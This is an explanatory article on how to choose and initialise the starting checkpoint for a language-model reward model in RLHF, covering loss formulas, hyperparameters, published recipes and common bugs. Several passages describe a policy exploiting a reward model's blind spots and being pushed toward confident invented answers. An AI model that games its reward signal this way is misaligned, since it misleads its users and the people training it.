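# Choosing the starting checkpoint for a language-model reward model

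## Reward models and the checkpoints they start from

A reward model is a language model retrained to grade text instead of writing it. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Training raises the score for answers that people, or another model acting as judge, prefer. Developers use the scores to train chat models and to pick the best of several answers once a model is in use.

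In practice, training a reward model begins from a starting checkpoint, which is the set of weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that an earlier training run saved. A team may have several to choose from, such as a raw language model, the same model after it has learned to follow instructions, or a chat model that another company released. These often share an architecture and much of their training history, but each was trained on different data.

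### The training pipeline

The sequence opens with pretraining on text. The network reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training raises the probability of the token that did come next. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, write the quantity to maximize as a sum over the passage:

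Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the token at position i. The product is a base checkpoint. It writes fluently, but it continues a text the way its training corpus would, and nothing in the objective makes it do what a user asks.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with that. Developers collect demonstrations, which are example answers written by a person or another model, and train the base checkpoint to reproduce them token by token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. The model that SFT produces is called the supervised policy, or SFT policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here are tokens. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which describes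 Nvidia's toolkit for this kind of training, treats SFT as a prerequisite for the later steps because a base checkpoint is very unlikely to follow instructions.

A demonstration gives one acceptable answer, with no worse answer to compare it with. A preference pair adds that comparison by giving two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a single prompt could yield 6 to 36 pairs. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time, so even a very good reward model will contradict a fair share of the labels.

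Human ranking is also slow and expensive, and much of the later work uses cheaper methods. For *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained some of their own reward models on pairs that GPT-4o had judged. Jiang and colleagues describe datasets labeled by a rule of thumb instead of a judge. One rule is that the answer with more upvotes on a question-and-answer site is better, and another is that a reference answer is always better than a model's own attempt. Either rule can supply data for an extra training stage, discussed later, before the reward model trains on carefully labeled pairs.

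Once they had the pairs, Ouyang and colleagues removed the layer that produces token probabilities from the supervised policy and trained the rest to output one number through a new final layer, the score head.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The usual training objective goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to one prompt. The model turns them into a probability that A is the preferred one:

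P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Put another way, the difference between the two scores is the log odds that A wins, which is the reading of the score in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier application of the same recipe to summaries of Reddit posts. The loss on a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the labeler chose:

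loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and e^−0.8 is about 0.45, so the probability is 1/1.45, or 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeler had chosen the other answer, the same scores would have given a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17.

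The slope of the loss determines how strongly each pair pushes the model to widen the gap. Its size is one minus the probability the model gives to the labeler's choice. In the example it is 0.31, and it would be 0.69 if the label were reversed. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore changes it very little. Most of the change comes from pairs that the model scores as close or ranks wrongly, and with labels this noisy, labelers would disagree with each other on some of those pairs.

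The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69, and a single score has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

### Putting the scores to work

In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. The language model's weights do not change.

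In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO limits the size of each update and repeats the cycle many times, for 256,000 answers in the InstructGPT runs.

A policy under this pressure will sooner or later find answers that the reward model overrates, the "blind spots" in Shen and colleagues' phrase. The standard protection is a penalty for drifting away from the policy that training started from, usually the supervised one. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy then earns

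r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives the answer, π_SFT(y | x) is the probability under the supervised policy, and β sets the price of drift. On average over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, hence the common name "KL penalty." Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. At that price, an answer that the policy has made a hundred times likelier than it was under the supervised policy gives up 0.02 × log 100, or about 0.09 of a point. Against the gap of 0.8 in the worked example that is a small charge. The penalty slows the drift toward overrated answers, but a large enough error in the scores will still pay for itself.

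PPO also needs a value function, a network that estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will go on to earn. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs from the reward model's weights, which Shen and colleagues describe as typical. Whatever the starting checkpoint contributed to the reward model can therefore affect the policy through both the reward scores and the value function.

The whole sequence of demonstrations, comparisons and policy training goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

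### Why training does not start from random weights

A network with random weights has no knowledge of English, and preference datasets are much too small to teach it the language. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues put the typical dataset for the final tuning stage at thousands to tens of thousands of pairs. The summarization dataset in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) has 92,858 training pairs. Malik and colleagues used one collection of 80,000 pairs and another of 270,000. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts for reward modeling produced roughly ten times as many pairs, but these overlap heavily because each answer appears in several of them.

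In 2021, Askell and colleagues pretrained their language models on 400 billion tokens. The larger of Malik and colleagues' two collections has 270,000 pairs. If we assume that each pair, including the prompt and both answers, averages 1,000 tokens, the collection would hold 270 million tokens, about 1/1,500 of the number used in the 2021 pretraining run.

Token counts overstate how much training signal the preference data provides. In pretraining, the network predicts every token and is given the right answer each time. A preference pair has only one label for its entire text, and a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. The 270,000 labels together therefore provide at most 34 kilobytes of information for adjusting the network's eight billion weights.

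A math item from RewardBench 2 shows what those few bits leave out. The prompt asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27, 73 and 80 degrees. The correct answer works through the angles and concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene. The wrong answers call it obtuse, and one claims that 80 is greater than 90. If the correct answer and a wrong one were a training pair, the label would show only which was better. It would not include the fact that 80 is less than 90, the meaning of "obtuse", or the fact that the answers differ on a point of geometry. A network that already represents those things can connect the label to them, while one that doesn't is more likely to rely on a shallow feature, such as the length of the answer.

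InstructGPT's reward model started from a pretrained checkpoint, but it still overfit its small set of preference pairs in a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together. It memorized the training pairs and got worse at ranking new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together, and they still stopped after one pass. Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes helped, but neither result suggests that preference pairs could replace pretraining. Training on the pairs mostly teaches a network which of the distinctions it can already draw should count toward the score, so the starting checkpoint has to supply those distinctions.

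### The candidate starting points

Five kinds of checkpoint are used, or have been tried, as starting points for reward models. The last two can come directly from the base checkpoint instead of from the one listed before them, so the table gives each checkpoint's usual parent and the training data that the parent did not have.

| Starting checkpoint | Usual parent | Data the parent has not seen | Example |
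|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | Random weights | Ordinary text in bulk | Llama 3.1 8B Base, in Malik and colleagues |
| Supervised policy | Base checkpoint | Demonstrations: prompts with one answer each to imitate | Tulu 3 8B SFT, in Malik and colleagues |
| Instruct or preference-tuned checkpoint | Supervised policy | Preference pairs, or the policy's own answers with rewards attached | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B DPO, in Malik and colleagues |
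| Preference model pretraining (PMP) checkpoint | Base checkpoint | Millions of public pairs, ranked by votes or by which edits other users reverted | The Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia mixture of Askell and colleagues |
| Demonstration-contrast checkpoint | Base checkpoint or supervised policy | Model samples, each marked as worse than a demonstration or other reference text | The "human-model" Reddit pairs of Askell and colleagues |

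The conventional starting checkpoint is the supervised policy, which Malik and colleagues call standard practice for a project's first reward model. They add that later rounds can start from a policy that RLHF has already improved. Projects do not always follow this convention. In the main text of the InstructGPT paper, the reward model starts from the supervised policy, but an appendix reports that, mostly for "historical reasons," the final one started from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on nine public language-processing datasets.

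Tulu 3, an open family of models, has a checkpoint for each stage of its training, including one tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. The Tulu 3 checkpoints and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base, so two reward models can share exactly the same pretraining and differ only in their later training. The data listed as new in that row of the table may also not be entirely new. Tulu 3 8B DPO was trained on the same preference mixture that Malik and colleagues then used to train many of their reward models, so a reward model that starts from it can be trained on the same comparisons a second time.

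Preference model pretraining (PMP) trains a model on comparisons built from plentiful, inexpensive data before training it on the small target datasets. Askell and colleagues built pairs from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism, then trained on them with the Bradley–Terry loss. A PMP checkpoint has therefore already been trained to score text when its main training begins, but on the preferences of website users, which may differ from those of the labelers.

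Demonstration contrast doesn't require a human ranking of the two texts. For their Reddit version, Askell and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to imitate the better text in each ranked pair, then replaced the worse text with a sample from that model. SPIN, a method that Shen and colleagues include in their toolkit, builds similar pairs from ordinary demonstrations but uses them to train a policy. A demonstration-contrast checkpoint may have seen the same demonstrations as a supervised policy, but it has also been trained to tell them apart from a model's attempts. This training could teach it to judge quality, or it could teach it to recognize machine-written text, which is of little use to a reward model that has to rank one machine-written answer above another.

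Preference training then changes the weights again, whichever of the five checkpoints they came from. The choice among the five depends on what knowledge, skill at comparing answers, and unwanted habits a checkpoint transfers to the reward model, and on how much of each remains after preference training.

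## Turning a language model into a reward model

A language model's body, a stack of transformer layers, converts the text up to each token into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Its output layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry to produce a probability for every possible next token. To build a reward model, developers keep the body and replace the output layer with a score head.

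Almost all of a reward model's weights come from the language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the method at OpenAI, used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, a hidden state of 1,280 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its output layer is a matrix of about 64 million entries. A score head for the same model needs 1,280 weights and a bias, a constant added to every score, so about one weight in 600,000 is new. The old output matrix often stays in the network too, because many models also use it to convert input tokens into vectors (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

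### Choosing the token to score

The body produces a hidden state at every token, and the head could score any of them. Each hidden state reflects only its own token and the ones before it, so only the last covers the whole answer. Developers usually end each answer with an end-of-sequence token and read the score there. In an example from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the reward model gives a summary ending in "leave me alone?" 0.65 at the end token, 0.24 at the question mark and −1.83 at "alone". The earlier numbers are not valid scores, because the loss applied only to the end token.

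Finding the end token takes some care because answers in a batch differ in length, and the software fills the gaps with padding tokens. The code behind *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* looks for the first padding token and steps back one. Many developers also use the end token for padding, in which case the search stops at the end token and returns the position before it, which in the example is the question mark. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, counts the real tokens and uses that count to locate the last one. This works when the padding is on the right, but text generation requires padding on the left, where the same method gives a position that is too early.

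Some answers have no end token because the policy reached its length limit first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that these truncated answers fall outside the reward model's training data and receive unpredictable scores. The N+ code gives them a fixed score of −1. Training examples can also be too long. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) cut them from the left, which removes part of the prompt but keeps as much of the answer as possible.

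### Initializing the head and fixing the scale

Write h(x, y) for the hidden state at the end of answer y to prompt x. The score is

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where w holds the head's weights, b is the bias, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The N+ code draws each starting weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the length of the hidden state. For the GPT-2 model above that is 0.028. The sum has d terms, so dividing by roughly √d keeps the first random scores near size 1 in small and large models alike, as long as the entries of h are themselves around 1.

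*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends starting PPO's value heads near zero instead. A score head that started at exactly zero would give every pair a probability of 0.5 and a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

The head's starting weights also affect the body. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) shows that the part of the Bradley–Terry loss gradient that reaches the body is proportional to w, the head's weight vector. A random head therefore updates the body in random directions before the head has learned anything about preferences, whereas a head near zero barely changes the body until w has learned something from the data. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding et al., 2024) argues that a random head can distort the features the checkpoint learned in pretraining, an effect earlier research had documented on image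 tasks.

The loss uses only score differences, so training never adjusts the bias. The N+ code sets it afterward from the demonstrations. Across four runs of the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model with different random seeds, validation accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, while the mean score had a standard deviation of 2.4. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the spread of the scores as well as the mean. In some experiments they retrained the reward model 19 times during policy training, each time with a new random head on the original language model. A change of scale between versions would have changed the effective strength of the KL penalty.

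### Learning rate and number of epochs

The learning rate sets the size of each update, and an epoch is one pass through the data. When training every weight, developers mostly choose a small learning rate and a single epoch. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and the LoRA recipes below use higher learning rates and two epochs. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trains the body through LoRA and the new score layer in full.

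| Recipe | Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 1.77 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 8 or 32 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 64 prompts |
| *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 64 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 64 |
| Yang and colleagues, all weights | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 512 |
| Yang and colleagues, LoRA | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 16 |
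| *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, LoRA | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 16 per device |

Ouyang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by up to 50 percent had little effect, but extra epochs quickly worsened the validation loss. *RLBFF* (2025) cites overfitting as the reason for stopping its Bradley–Terry models after one epoch. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) seems to contradict this, since it trained reward models for five epochs in one analysis without a significant drop in evaluation accuracy.

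Both the datasets and the measurements differ. If a model ranks a pair wrongly by 1 point, the loss is 1.31. If further training widens the error to 5 points, the loss rises to 5.01, but accuracy stays the same because the pair was already ranked wrongly. A model can therefore become badly overconfident while its accuracy holds steady. This matters for PPO, which uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

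### How the checkpoint shapes what the head learns

For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the bias drops out:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = w · ( h(x, A) − h(x, B) )

Suppose that the body stays frozen and only w learns. Let h⁺ be the hidden state of the answer the labeler chose, h⁻ that of the rejected one, and p the probability the model gives to the labeler's choice. One gradient step with learning rate η changes the head from w to

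w + η (1 − p) (h⁺ − h⁻)

The checkpoint produces both hidden states, and the label determines only which one is subtracted from the other. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives how the same step changes the score of an answer outside the training data. The score changes by η (1 − p) times h(new) · (h⁺ − h⁻), so it rises if the new answer's hidden state has a larger dot product with the chosen answer's hidden state than with the rejected one's.

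An invented example shows how much the starting checkpoint can matter. Suppose the hidden state has just two features, correctness and length, and two checkpoints represent them with different strengths. In the training pair, the winning answer is both correct and longer. Each checkpoint's reward head starts at w = 0, where p is 0.5, and takes one step of size 1. Each reward model then compares a correct answer with a longer, incorrect one.

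| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature difference in the training pair | (2, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Head after one step | (1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.5) |
| Feature difference in the new pair | (2, −1) | (0.5, −1) |
| Score difference in the new pair | 1.5 | −0.375 |
| Probability that the correct answer wins | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Both reward models were trained on the same label and ranked the training pair correctly, but the one from checkpoint B learned mainly that longer is better. More steps on that pair would strengthen the mistake. If B next trains on a pair whose winner is correct but shorter, its head moves to about (0.55, −0.09), and the probability it gives the new pair's winner rises from 0.41 to 0.59. Training on enough varied pairs can separate correctness from length in either checkpoint, but when there are few pairs, the result depends heavily on which feature the checkpoint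 represents more strongly.

Razin and colleagues tested generalization of this kind with real models. They wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, trained reward models to prefer agreement, and then paraphrased the answers. Reward models with a score head ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. When they instead computed the reward from the probability that the same language models gave to the answer's tokens, accuracy on the paraphrases was about 2 percent. The score head could use the hidden states, which already placed answers with the same meaning close together.

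The distance between two hidden states also affects how quickly the head learns. In the invented example, the training pair is twice as far apart in A as in B, so the same label moves A's head twice as far. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, Xie and colleagues found that among pairs with similar prediction errors, those with more distant hidden states produced larger gradients. Reasoning pairs, such as a correct program and a copy with one bug, were the closest together and received the weakest updates. Reweighting each pair to offset its distance raised reasoning accuracy by 3 to 8 points in four set-ups, and the overall average by 1 to 2. Reweighting changes the size of an update but not its direction, so in checkpoint B the head would still learn more about length than about correctness.

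### What full fine-tuning changes

Training a reward model usually updates the body too, so the features can change. Checkpoint B could learn to represent correctness more strongly. At first, though, the gradient would favor length, because the gradient on each feature is proportional to its weight in the head, and after the first step length has twice the weight of correctness. The second pair would reverse that. Razin and colleagues show that training the body adds terms to their formula without removing the original one. Their experimental results matched the frozen-feature predictions even though they trained all the weights.

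Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches using Gemma 2B-it, a small chat model from Google. They trained one reward model with the body frozen, updating only the head, and another with the body also tuned using LoRA. When the training set grew from 8,000 to 400,000 pairs, accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection rose from 62.2 to 63.8 percent with the frozen body and from 66.1 to 72.1 percent with the tuned one. The inherited features were not enough by themselves, and the larger dataset helped mainly when the body could adapt.

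With only 8,000 pairs, the tuned version scored lower than the frozen one on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (65.1 versus 68.8 percent). The two scored almost the same on MT-Bench, a second outside test.

### Keeping the language head

One way to limit damage to the inherited features is to keep the output layer and continue training it on text while the score head learns preferences. In the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) of Yang and colleagues, both heads read the same hidden states, and the total loss is

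(1 − α) × (Bradley–Terry loss) + α × (text loss)

The text loss that worked best is −log σ(β log π(y⁺ | x)), where π(y⁺ | x) is the probability the language head gives the chosen answer, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and β is 0.1. This loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely, so the hidden states have to remain useful for generating text, even though the language head isn't used to compute the score. The default weight α on this loss is 0.01, and setting it to 0 or 0.1 gave worse results on the outside tests.

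The table gives accuracy in percent for reward models that all started from Gemma 2B-it.

| Training pairs | Same collection: plain | GRM | HHH-Alignment: plain | GRM | MT-Bench: plain | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | 68.8 | 71.5 | 70.3 | 78.7 | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

The largest gains were on HHH-Alignment. Policies trained with PPO against GRM also beat those trained against the plain reward model on 68 of 100 prompts and lost on 27, with GPT-4o as the judge. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the policies could exploit errors in the reward model more easily than usual, and GRM's advantage could be smaller in a run with the penalty.

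A later baseline makes the size of this 2024 improvement less certain. On RewardBench, Yang and colleagues reported 68.2 for their plain model and 71.5 for a GRM with a linear head, both trained on 400,000 pairs. Xie and colleagues later reached 72.25 with a plain Bradley–Terry model from the same checkpoint, using 80,000 pairs from the same collection and an extensive search over learning rates. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but some of GRM's advantage on this benchmark may have come from a weakly tuned baseline. GRMs also still differ in the values they inherit from their starting checkpoints, despite keeping the language head.

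Cheng and colleagues had mixed results with a similar addition, a plain language-modeling loss on the preferred answers, which preference model pretraining also uses. When they trained LLaMA-7B on general preferences, accuracy fell on every test set as they raised the weight of this loss. The loss was more useful in a second stage, when they adapted the reward model to specialized preferences in areas such as business and literature. At a weight of 0.1, it helped preserve the general preferences learned earlier, while average accuracy on the specialized ones fell only from 83.07 to 82.90 percent.

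The strength of the text loss may explain part of the difference from GRM. For an answer of normal length, GRM's formula puts an effective weight of about 0.001 (α times β) on the log-probability of the chosen answer. The smallest weight that Cheng and colleagues tried, taken as written, was about 100 times larger.

### Generative judges

A generative judge keeps the whole output layer and has no new head. The developer gives it the prompt, the answer and a question such as whether the answer is good, then takes the score from the probability of "Yes", often relative to "No". If u_Yes and u_No are the rows of the output matrix for those two tokens, then

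log P(Yes) − log P(No) = (u_Yes − u_No) · h

apart from any bias in the output layer. This has the same form as a score head, but here the checkpoint supplies the weights as well as the features. A generative judge can therefore rank answers before it has trained on a single preference pair. It also depends on the checkpoint to understand the question, which puts a base checkpoint at a disadvantage. Some judges write a critique before the verdict, and then the quality of that writing matters too.

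Razin and colleagues found that their main conclusions about score heads also hold for judges whose score is the probability of "Yes". In *RLBFF*, the generative judges train for three epochs and the models with a score head for one.

### Faults and how they appear in training

In a normal run, the loss starts near 0.69 and accuracy near 50 percent. The N+ reward models finished with validation accuracies of 63, 67 and 69 percent at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The scores of the chosen answers fluctuated during training, which isn't a fault in itself, and the gap between chosen and rejected scores is more informative.

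| Fault | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The code reads both scores from the same prompt token, before either answer begins | Both answers get the same score, so the loss stays at 0.69 and accuracy at chance |
| The code reads the token just before the end token | Training curves look normal, but scores shift when other software reads the true end token |
| The code mishandles padding | An answer's score changes with the length of the other answers in its batch |
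| The head starts too large or the learning rate is too high | The first loss is well above 0.69, or the loss spikes and score gaps widen without better validation accuracy |
| Training runs for too many epochs | Training loss drops when the second pass begins while validation loss rises, even if validation accuracy holds |

Two of these faults can occur even when the training curves look normal, so it helps to score the same answers with both the reward-model training code and the policy-training code and compare the results. Small differences are normal. For the 6.9-billion-parameter N+ model, switching from right to left padding changed the average score by about 0.0005. A much larger difference would suggest a bug.

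Larger reward models can also be unstable to train. Ouyang and colleagues found that 175-billion-parameter reward models could reach a lower validation loss than 6-billion-parameter ones, but their training was less stable, which made them worse starting points for PPO's value function. Partly for that reason, the team used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size.

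## Starting from the supervised policy

The supervised policy became the usual starting checkpoint through a few OpenAI and Meta papers, beginning with a 2019 experiment with GPT-2 and ending with *Llama 2* (2023), which describes Meta's family of open chat models. However, the final reward model clearly started from a supervised policy in only one of the four papers below.

| Paper | Starting checkpoint | Parameters | Demonstrations behind the checkpoint | Preference data | Stated reason |
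|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | GPT-2 trained further on books | 774 million | None | About 5,000 choices of the best of four continuations | It "needs to understand language" |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | GPT-2 | 774 million | None | About 60,000 choices of the best of four summaries | The same |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Supervised summarizer | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | About 117,000 | 64,832 pairs | None alongside the method |
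| Ouyang and colleagues, final model | GPT-3 tuned on nine public datasets | 6 billion | None from labelers | Rankings of four to nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts | "Mostly for historical reasons" |
| *Llama 2* | A chat model | Several sizes, up to 70 billion | 27,540 from Meta's annotators | About 1.4 million pairs of Meta's own, plus public pairs | Reward model and chat model should share knowledge |

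### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

Ziegler and colleagues had no supervised policy in the sense used here. For summaries, they started the reward model from the pretrained GPT-2. For the style tasks, where the model had to continue a book passage in a happy or vividly descriptive way, they first trained GPT-2 further on a collection of books. This exposed it to more fiction, but the passages weren't selected for being happy or descriptive. In both cases, the policy started from the same weights as the reward model.

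GPT-2 was a good enough starting checkpoint for the style tasks. Policies trained with 5,000 labels did about as well as those trained with 20,000, and labelers preferred their continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for happiness and 86 percent for description. The team cites earlier evidence that models trained only to predict text can learn to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples. The base checkpoint probably already represented the difference between happy and unhappy text, so the score head only had to learn from the labels how to use it.

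Results were worse for summarization, where the policy trained with 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent on news articles. The team suspected that labelers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, a reward model started from a better checkpoint could have learned the same preference for copying.

When Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model during policy training, they started each time from the original language model instead of the improved policy. They refer readers to a later section for the reason, but that section only explains why the reward model and the policy are separate networks. The policy trained on two million episodes and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels, and the team couldn't get one network to do both jobs well without overfitting the labels. This doesn't settle which weights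 the reward model should start from.

The switch to a supervised policy came in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. OpenAI fine-tuned its models on Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. These supervised models generated the first summaries for labelers to compare, served as a baseline, and were the starting point for both the policy and the reward model. The description of the method doesn't explain why the reward model started there. OpenAI may have chosen the supervised model simply because it was already available and had trained on posts in the right layout.

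Labelers preferred the new policies' summaries to the ones people had written, but this doesn't show that the reward model's starting checkpoint helped, because OpenAI had also moved to larger models, worked more closely with its labelers and stopped collecting labels continuously during policy training. The balance of data was also unusual, with nearly twice as many demonstrations for the supervised checkpoint as comparisons for the reward model. Llama 2 had about 50 of Meta's own comparisons for every demonstration. With that much preference data, there is less reason to expect the supervised stage to affect the finished reward model.

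InstructGPT's final reward model started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public datasets rather than from the supervised policy. Those datasets include ARC, BoolQ, DROP and RACE, and most test question answering or reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues disclose this starting point in an appendix, where they also report "similar results" from plain GPT-3 and from the supervised policy.

The InstructGPT remark compares three starting checkpoints on one preference dataset, which is the comparison a developer would want, but it gives no accuracies or number of runs. "Similar" could refer to how well the reward models ranked unseen pairs or to the policies that PPO produced. Small differences would also have been hard to detect. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI trained between 3 and 10 copies of each reward model with different random seeds and kept the best, because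 the data order and the randomly initialized score head both affected the result. The remark is evidence against a large advantage for the supervised start, but it doesn't rule out an advantage of a point or two.

The final InstructGPT reward model and policies shared no fine-tuning. PPO started from GPT-3 models that had trained for two epochs on the demonstrations, with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in. The 175-billion-parameter policy also had different pretrained weights from the reward model, which had only 6 billion parameters.

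### Llama 2's argument about knowledge

Meta gives the fullest reason of the four. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, starting both from what *Llama 2* calls "pretrained chat model checkpoints". The phrase could mean the supervised policy or a version already trained with RLHF (Meta produced five). Meta says that a reward model started this way "knows" what the chat model knows. Otherwise, an "information mismatch" between the two could favor hallucinations, which are invented statements presented as fact.

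For example, suppose a user asks when a minor nineteenth-century bridge opened. The policy can name a year or answer "I don't know." If the reward model's weights contain no information about the bridge, its score can depend only on the style of the answer. If it has learned to favor specific answers, it might give any year a score of 1 and "I don't know" a score of 0. PPO would then push the policy toward naming a year, whether or not the year is right.

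Now suppose the reward model can recognize the correct date. It gives 1 for the right year, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for admitting ignorance. If the policy's answer is right with probability q, naming a year earns an average reward of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. This is above 0 only when q is above one half, so the policy has an incentive to name a year when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and to admit ignorance otherwise.

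In this example the harm comes from a reward model with too little knowledge. One with more knowledge than the policy would still penalize invented dates. The argument therefore requires only that the starting checkpoint have at least as much knowledge as the policy, so a larger model could serve as well as the policy's own weights. But if labelers don't check the facts and accept wrong years as readily as right ones, preference training will train the reward model to ignore the year, whatever knowledge the checkpoint contained.

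The argument supports choosing a reward model with the same pretraining as the policy over one pretrained on less text, but it doesn't favor the chat checkpoint over the base checkpoint it was trained from. Meta describes the shared knowledge as coming from pretraining, and the base checkpoint has been through all of that. The supervised stage added tens of thousands of examples, which can't have contributed many facts by comparison.

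Meta reports no experiment to support this argument. InstructGPT comes closest to a test, because its 6-billion-parameter reward model graded a 175-billion-parameter policy that had presumably retained far more facts. In preliminary experiments, Ouyang and colleagues found that 6-billion-parameter reward models "led to equally strong PPO models". They also found that on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, the rate of invented statements was 21 percent for InstructGPT and 41 percent for GPT-3. But a reward model can check such answers against the prompt, so these tasks require little stored knowledge.

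TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that models often answer falsely, is more relevant because the prompt doesn't supply the facts. Most of the PPO models were somewhat more truthful and informative on it than GPT-3. The exception was a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size even though its reward model was larger than the policy itself. If a knowledge gap were the main danger, the largest policy should have done worst compared with GPT-3, since its reward model was about 29 times smaller. These results don't support the argument, though they come from only one benchmark, and truthfulness on it depends on more than stored facts.

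Llama 2's pipeline also had a knowledge gap that the choice of starting checkpoint for the reward model could not close. In rejection sampling, the policy trains on the winning answers from best-of-N sampling as if they were demonstrations. Meta generated these answers only with its 70-billion-parameter chat model and trained the smaller chat models on them, so the smaller models were learning to reproduce answers that could contain facts they did not otherwise know. Meta left the study of the effects for later work.

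### Familiarity with the format and with the policy's answers

A supervised checkpoint has also been trained on the chat format. Llama 2's supervised stage used a special token to separate prompts from answers, and the dialogues in Meta's preference data average 3.9 turns. A base checkpoint would have to learn what the separator means and how to keep track of who is speaking. Meta doesn't mention this advantage in explaining its choice, and it would be small at Meta's scale, since 1.4 million comparisons with two answers each give the reward model about 2.8 million examples of the format. A team with 5,000 comparisons would give a base checkpoint only about 10,000.

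*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives a reason to doubt that starting from the supervised policy's weights helps a reward model rank answers that the policy wrote. OpenAI measured how often labelers preferred the summary with the higher log-probability under the supervised model. When both summaries came from policies trained with human feedback, this happened 50 percent of the time or less, which is no better than chance. The reward models matched the labelers' preferences on 62 percent of such pairs. The supervised model's probabilities are therefore a poor guide to quality, though its hidden states may contain more information about it, as Razin and colleagues' paraphrase test suggests.

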